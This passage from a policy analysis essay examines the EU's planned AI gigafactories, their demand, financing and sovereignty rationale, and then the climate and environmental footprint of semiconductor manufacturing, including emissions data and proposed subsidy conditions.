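An anchor customer commits to most of the capacity, often before the centre opens. Mistral is the only obvious European candidate, and it had already agreed with the company Fluidstack on a French site planned to hold 500,000 H100 equivalents, five times as many as a gigafactory.

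Hess and Sieker therefore prefer the multi-client model. It would probably mean giving up the goal of training frontier models, and the gigafactories would have to compete with "neoclouds", young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Several neoclouds are European, so the gigafactories could not rely on being in Europe to attract customers. They would need to offer ready-made software, help with getting started and continuing support.

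The brief ends with three tests for proposals:

- Bidders should estimate demand and support the estimate with commitments, such as letters of intent from customers.
- The project should have a realistic goal that fits Europe's AI industry.
- It should offer customers something that they cannot get from neoclouds or the large cloud companies.

Hess and Sieker show that Europe has too few frontier labs for the anchor model. But they do not estimate how much computing smaller European customers would buy, and they acknowledge that this demand is hard to assess, so they have not shown that these customers would use the capacity of 100,000 chips. Their preferred model therefore needs the demand test at least as much as the one they reject.

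In May 2025, Hess called on the EU to start with a single pilot gigafactory and assess its effects before building more (*Eine Gigafactory reicht vorerst*, "One gigafactory is enough for now"). She expected this to save billions and reduce the strain on the environment.

In a March talk, *A Critical Appraisal of the EU AI Compute Strategy*, Hess (2026) compared three official descriptions of the gigafactories and concluded that there was "no agreement on the purpose". That is a little harsh, because all three concerned very large models, although they broadened over time from developing and training models to include later stages such as everyday use. Still, the choice of purpose affects what Europe should build, because training a large model from scratch usually requires all the chips to be on one site, while several smaller sites can share the work of running it.

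### What the EU decided in 2026

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* created the legal basis for the gigafactories in January 2026. Its preamble refers to "ever-growing demand for AI computing facilities" but gives no figure. It bases the size of the centres on what the next frontier models are expected to need, but the intended users are a much wider group that includes researchers, small companies and the public sector.

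In July EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactory sites, two more than originally planned. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public sector as an anchor customer that will help attract more than €20 billion in private investment. The details are in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
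|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money per site in total | €500 million | €1 billion |

National governments must at least match the EU's planned €5 billion, which brings the planned public money to about €10 billion. Only €1 billion of the EU's contribution is firm, and the other €4 billion depends on the next EU budget.

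The public authorities will buy computing time for five years once a site is running, but the companies behind the site must finance the building, equipment and operation themselves. This protects taxpayers if a site never opens. The EU will spend no more than 17% of what the computing equipment costs, so even if national governments double that amount, most of the income has to come from other customers.

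The call includes much of what Hess and Sieker asked for, although nothing indicates that their brief was the reason. Bidders must show customer interest, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). But a letter of intent is weak evidence because it does not oblige anyone to buy, unlike the take-or-pay contracts that Micron's customers have signed.

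At the medium sites, half of the computing time the authorities initially buy will come with managed tools for developers, and the other half will come as ready-to-use AI services for public offices and small companies. This is close to the support that Hess and Sieker recommended. The plan's goal is its least settled part, because the same sites are supposed to train frontier models, serve small companies and make Europe more independent.

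Nobody yet knows how convincing the bids will be. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027, because member states needed more time to approve their share of the funding.

### Can computing capacity create its own demand?

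Supporters of the plan can answer that demand depends on supply. Start-ups don't design products around computing power they can't afford, and universities don't plan experiments they can't run. Today's orders would then understate how much computing power Europeans would use if it were cheaper. The guaranteed public purchases also create some demand directly.

This is plausible for small users but much less so for frontier labs, which need researchers, data and capital as well as chips. Waiting for users is also a bigger problem than with a road or a railway, because new generations of AI chips quickly make the old ones less attractive. Supporters would have to show that demand will arrive within a few years.

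Gigafactories now look less likely to stand empty than they did when Hess and Sieker wrote. The memory shortage shows that AI data centres worldwide are buying more hardware than the industry can supply. But much of this demand comes from American companies, and the call allows them to become anchor customers. Open Future, a think tank on digital policy, cites a Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for around 65% of European data centre demand by 2028. Services that anchor customers sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from the call's general sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen the users. The gigafactories could therefore end up mainly serving American companies, on which Europe wants to depend less.

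### The argument from sovereignty

The Commission also argues that Europe needs its own computing capacity to depend less on other countries. According to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026), the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) quotes a Commission report warning that dependence on foreign cloud companies exposes European data to foreign governments and puts services at risk of interruption. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called access to computing on this scale a "strategic necessity". On this view, some unused capacity is acceptable, as it is in a fab.

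The gigafactory call provides some protection. A European-controlled company must lead each project, the sites must be in the EU, and their core data must stay there. Bidders also have to plan for European-controlled software by the fourth year of operation. The chips will be harder to replace than the software. Bidders may propose European ones for the second phase, but the call doesn't require them, and until then most AI chips will probably be American designs made in Taiwan. Washington could restrict the next delivery, as it has done to China. Chips already installed would keep working, though, which makes a gigafactory safer than renting capacity from an American cloud company that could cut off access.

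Sovereignty is a good reason to have some European computing capacity, but it doesn't show that Europe needs 600,000 H100 equivalents, the minimum for all seven sites after expansion. How much it needs depends on how much sensitive work ministries, hospitals and energy companies have. In her March talk, Hess asked about demand from ministries and critical sectors, and an answer would help governments more than another general estimate of AI demand.

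The two-phase design offers some of the caution she wanted. A medium site would open at about the size of JUPITER, Germany's largest AI factory, which has around 24,000 H100 equivalents. But seven sites would start together instead of one, and the main condition for expanding them is money from the next EU budget. That budget begins in 2028, while sites chosen in early 2027 might not open until the second half of 2028. Governments could therefore have to commit most of the money before they know who uses the first chips. They would do better to release each site's money once European customers are using a good part of its initial capacity.

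## How much does making chips harm the climate and the environment?

Chip fabs cause between 0.1 and 0.2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, counting emissions on site and from the energy they buy. For 2023, 28 manufacturers with 68% of the world's capacity reported about 58 million tonnes. Scaling this up to the whole industry gives about 85 million. *The environmental impact of microchips*, by the Belgian research centre imec, gives a lower figure of around 50 million tonnes of CO2 a year. This small share will probably grow with demand for chips, and it doesn't include the harm fabs can do to water and soil.

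In *Chip Production's Ecological Footprint*, published by interface in June 2024, Hess maps the harm that making chips does to the climate and the environment. She identifies front-end manufacturing as the main source. It takes more than 1,000 steps and about 300 chemicals, and studies she cites found that it uses 4 to 13 times as much energy as back-end manufacturing.

### Gases, electricity, water and "forever chemicals"

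Fabs use reactive gases to etch circuit patterns into wafers and to clean residue from the chambers of their machines. Many of these gases contain fluorine and trap thousands of times as much heat as CO2. These fluorinated gases account for 80 to 90% of a fab's direct emissions, meaning those from its own site. One of them, CF4, stays in the atmosphere for about 50,000 years.

Electricity is the largest source of greenhouse gases in chip production. Production machines use about 56% of it, and cooling, ventilation and other services use the rest. An EUV lithography machine uses roughly ten times as much electricity as an advanced DUV machine, but one EUV exposure can replace several DUV exposures, so EUV can save electricity overall at 7 nanometres (Hess and Semenova 2025, *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*). Export controls force SMIC to make its 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, which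 probably raises its electricity use per chip and does a small amount of environmental harm.

A large fab uses up to 38 million litres of water a day, the same amount that 300,000 people in Germany use. Most of it becomes ultrapure water for manufacturing. The harm depends on how scarce water is locally and how much the fab returns to its source. Taiwanese fabs, which often face shortages, recycle about 80% of their water, while European fabs recycle 10 to 14%.

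PFAS, or "forever chemicals", are a large family of fluorinated substances that do not break down in nature and can build up in the body. The electronics and chip industry uses 163 of them, many in the light-sensitive coatings and other liquids for lithography. By one estimate in Hess's study, 5% of the PFAS that chipmakers use enters the environment during production. Much of the rest ends up in hazardous wastewater, which needs careful treatment.

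In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS, with 12-year exemptions for some uses. The industry expects replacing PFAS in many lithography processes to take from 15 to more than 20 years. Older fabs have this problem too, because even a 28-nanometre chip requires several generations of lithography, each with its own chemicals.

### What a few kilograms of gas do

To compare gases, companies measure them in CO2 equivalent, the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming, usually over 100 years. One kilogram of nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), a common cleaning gas, warms the climate as much as 17.4 tonnes of CO2.

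Only 1 to 5% of the NF3 in a cleaning chamber passes through without reacting. According to one study that Hess and Semenova cite, abatement equipment can destroy about 70% of this remaining gas, on average, before it leaves the building.

| Abatement | NF3 released | CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 kg | 52.2 tonnes |
| On half of the chambers | 1.95 kg | 33.9 tonnes |
| On all chambers | 0.9 kg | 15.7 tonnes |

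The middle row is typical of an older fab, where abatement equipment fits only at some steps. Engineers can plan for it throughout a new fab. The actual saving is a little smaller than the table shows, because abatement uses a lot of energy and can create other greenhouse gases.

Abatement works less well for CF4, which is very hard to destroy. CF4 makes up 11% of the fluorinated gas that fabs use but 32% of the resulting emissions, while NF3 makes up 70% of the gas used and 22% of the emissions. Relative to the amount used, CF4 causes about nine times as much warming as NF3, although its warming factor is much lower.

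Fabs have also replaced another cleaning gas, C2F6, with NF3. Hess warned in 2024 that this could increase warming because NF3 has a higher warming factor. The figures she published with Semenova a year later suggest that the switch reduces warming, since 70% of the C2F6 passed through the chamber without reacting.

### What chipmakers report

Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard that sorts emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers direct emissions, scope 2 covers emissions from purchased energy, and scope 3 covers emissions from suppliers and from the products that contain the chips. Hess and Semenova collected figures for all three from companies' annual sustainability reports.

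They started with 59 companies that each process more than 100,000 wafers a month, and found usable data for 28, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Infineon. Others published no English report or did not separate chips from the rest of their business. Most of the Chinese companies on the list lacked usable data, so the sample misses much of China's expansion in legacy chips.

| Reported by the 28 companies | 2015 | 2023 | Change |
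|---|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions (million tonnes) | 15.4 | 18.9 | +23% |
| Emissions from purchased energy (million tonnes) | 22.7 | 38.9 | +71% |
| Emissions of suppliers and users (million tonnes)* | 11.7 | 87.4 | +647% |
| Energy use (gigawatt-hours) | 58,326 | 131,278 | +125% |

*Without Wolfspeed, an American chipmaker.

Energy use grew faster than the world's wafer capacity, which rose by 80%. Hess and Semenova suggest that more complex chips are one reason. More complete reporting may be another, because they filled gaps in the data only for Samsung. Before 2020, Samsung published combined figures for chips and consumer devices, so they estimated the chip division's share from later years.

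Direct emissions peaked at 27.2 million tonnes in 2021 and then fell by 30% in two years. Hess and Semenova suspect that the main cause of the fall was the slump in memory chips, when some fabs ran at only 60-odd per cent of capacity. Memory chips have many layers, which require a lot of etching and cleaning.

Samsung's chip division accounted for almost half of the fall. Its direct emissions dropped from 7.3 to 3.5 million tonnes. The slump alone probably doesn't explain this, because going from a full fab to 60% utilisation would cut gas use by about 40%, but Samsung's emissions fell by 52%. Better abatement may explain the difference, and Samsung has reported installing 16 new gas treatment facilities.

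Emissions from purchased energy are harder to interpret because companies can calculate them in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local power grid. The market-based method also counts contracts and renewable energy certificates. A certificate confirms that someone generated a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, but a fab can buy one from another grid or another year while it runs on coal power. The table uses market-based figures.

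The difference between location-based and market-based emissions is large. In 2024, 17 companies reported a total of 47.3 million tonnes of location-based emissions, according to interface's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer* website. That is more than the market-based total for all 29 companies then in the sample, 39.9 million. Intel's location-based figure was more than 30 times its market-based one. A long-term contract with a new wind farm also lowers the market-based figure, so a large gap does not prove that a company's renewable energy purchases are useless. But Greenpeace estimated that certificates make up 84% of the industry's renewable energy.

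The increase in scope 3 emissions mostly reflects fuller reporting. Only eight of the 28 companies published a total for every year. Wolfspeed, which makes power chips for electric cars and other machines, reported more than 300 million tonnes for 2023, 13 times as much as Intel. It counts the emissions of the products that contain its chips, which most chipmakers leave out. Including Wolfspeed would raise the 2023 total from 87.4 to 395.3 million tonnes.

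Companies also use different measures of progress. TSMC reports emissions per wafer layer, while SK Hynix reports them relative to sales. The second measure is especially misleading during a shortage. DRAM prices rose so much in the year to the third quarter of 2026 that a typical maker could report a 78% fall in emissions relative to sales, even if its emissions rose in line with its shipments. Hess and Semenova want an industry-wide unit. One option they discuss is emissions per square centimetre of silicon, which price changes would not distort.

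### Why direct emissions are rising again

In January 2026 Hess and Maria Nowicka, a colleague at interface, added another year of data. *Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again* (2026) puts the 29 companies' direct emissions at 19.2 million tonnes in 2023 and reports a 7% rise in 2024, to about 20.5 million. The website's figure for 2024, nearly 64 million tonnes, looks like a mistake.

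Hess and Nowicka hypothesize that demand for memory chips, partly from AI, is driving the increase. They argue that the taller DRAM stacks in high-bandwidth memory require more etching and cleaning. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had the biggest rise in direct emissions, from 2.3 to 3.7 million tonnes. Samsung's emissions also rose, while Micron, which had only just entered the high-bandwidth memory market in earnest, saw hardly any change.

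SK Hynix's increase of 1.4 million tonnes is about as large as the net increase for all 29 companies. Since Samsung's emissions rose too, the combined emissions of the remaining companies must have fallen. This pattern fits the memory hypothesis better than it fits a general rise in chip production. But part of Samsung's increase may only reflect a change in reporting, because 2024 was the first year the company included its use of NF3.

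Hess and Nowicka do not attribute a specific share of emissions to AI chips. High-bandwidth memory was only about 5% of the DRAM market in 2024, and they name conventional DRAM as the main source of demand that year. They expect AI to have a clearer effect on the figures for 2025 and 2026.

SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, cites a forecast that emissions from making AI processors will rise from 1.8 million tonnes in 2024 to 21.6 million in 2030, mainly because of high-bandwidth memory. Even then, they would make up only about 8.7% of emissions from chip fabrication.

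In *The hidden ecological costs of AI*, Hess objects that the debate about AI data centres looks only at their electricity and water use. However, her 2024 study found that running data centres causes far more emissions than making their hardware. For phones and laptops, production usually causes more emissions than use.

### What if Europe builds more fabs?

Hess's 2024 study also estimated emissions from European chip production, including suppliers, if the EU reached its goal of producing 20% of the world's chips by 2030. Emissions would rise from 10.7 million tonnes in 2021 to about 84 million with an unchanged energy mix, to 70 million if renewables supplied 42.5% of the energy, and to 39 million with only renewable energy. For comparison, the EU's chemical industry emitted 52 million tonnes in 2021.

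In the calculation, the number of wafers made in Europe grows fivefold, because Europe's share rises from 8 to 20% while world production doubles. It also assumes that emissions per wafer rise by 5.79% a year, as they had at one large foundry since 2013.

The same method gives about 49 million tonnes instead of 84 million if the share is 11.7%, as the Commission forecasts, rather than 20%. The foundry's figures may not suit Europe either, where fabs mostly make legacy chips and may emit less per wafer. The scenarios also don't quite fit the foundry's data. Switching to renewables removes 54% of the emissions in the projection, but suppliers and users caused 51% of the foundry's emissions in 2022, and cleaner power at the fab would not remove those.

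More emissions in Europe would not necessarily raise the global total. If a new fab in Saxony replaces one in South Korea, it may well run on cleaner electricity. In 2022 renewables supplied 19% of Europe's energy but 4% of South Korea's and Taiwan's. Hess also recognises that Europe has left the dirtiest production steps to other countries. Her projection is a useful warning about how much pollution Europe might have to manage, but it doesn't show that building fabs there is bad for the climate.

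### Should subsidies come with environmental conditions?

In September 2024, Hess published "Viel Zuckerbrot, wenig Peitsche" ("Plenty of carrot, little stick") in the IPG Journal, a German magazine on international politics. According to interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications*, she argued that Europe is massively expanding its chip industry and should tie subsidies to sustainable production.

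In her study from that June, Hess suggests that the conditions governments set could include a minimum share of renewable energy or investment in less harmful chemicals. She sees a precedent in how the United States carried out its CHIPS Act. She also recommends more research into sustainable production and long-term contracts with renewable energy projects in place of certificates. If certificates counted, a company could meet a minimum share by buying cheap ones.

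The industry's most serious objection is about competitiveness. ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, expects Europe's share of chip production to fall from 8.1% to 5.9% by 2045 without additional subsidies (ZVEI (2025)). If Europe already struggles to attract fabs, expensive conditions could send some of them to countries with dirtier electricity. Hess's two studies don't estimate what her conditions would cost, so they don't show how likely this is. The objection is weaker for conditions that good fabs already meet. For example, GlobalFoundries, which has a large fab in Dresden, reports using abatement equipment almost everywhere.

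The chip industry's record gives little reason to rely on its climate pledges alone. *Transparency, Ambition, and Collaboration* (2023), by BCG, SEMI and the Semiconductor Climate Consortium, describes an industry effort to reach net zero by 2050. But earlier voluntary targets for fluorinated gases brought no clear fall in total emissions. Chipmakers did become more efficient, as they claim. Over about ten years, they slightly reduced emissions per square centimetre of wafer, but world capacity grew by 69%.

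Another reply is that chips save energy elsewhere. A study for ZVEI presents microelectronics as a driver of Europe's climate goals, and Hess agrees that electric cars, smart grids and renewable energy need chips. Company reports can't show how large the savings are, because they don't count the emissions that products avoid. Large savings would be a reason to make more chips, but they wouldn't justify making them without abatement, since an electric car saves just as much fuel if the fab that made its chips destroyed its waste gases.

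Requiring abatement equipment throughout a new fab is a sensible condition because adding it later is difficult, and inspectors can check that it is installed and running. An immediate ban on PFAS would be much harder to justify because many lithography processes have no substitute yet. Governments could instead require strict wastewater treatment and fund the search for alternatives. The EU already supports such research through GENESIS, a project for more sustainable chip manufacturing described in Fraunhofer's *More Sustainable Microchip Production* (2026). Any subsidised fab should also publish its location-based emissions and its emissions per square centimetre of silicon, which would cost little and make it possible to check the industry's claims.
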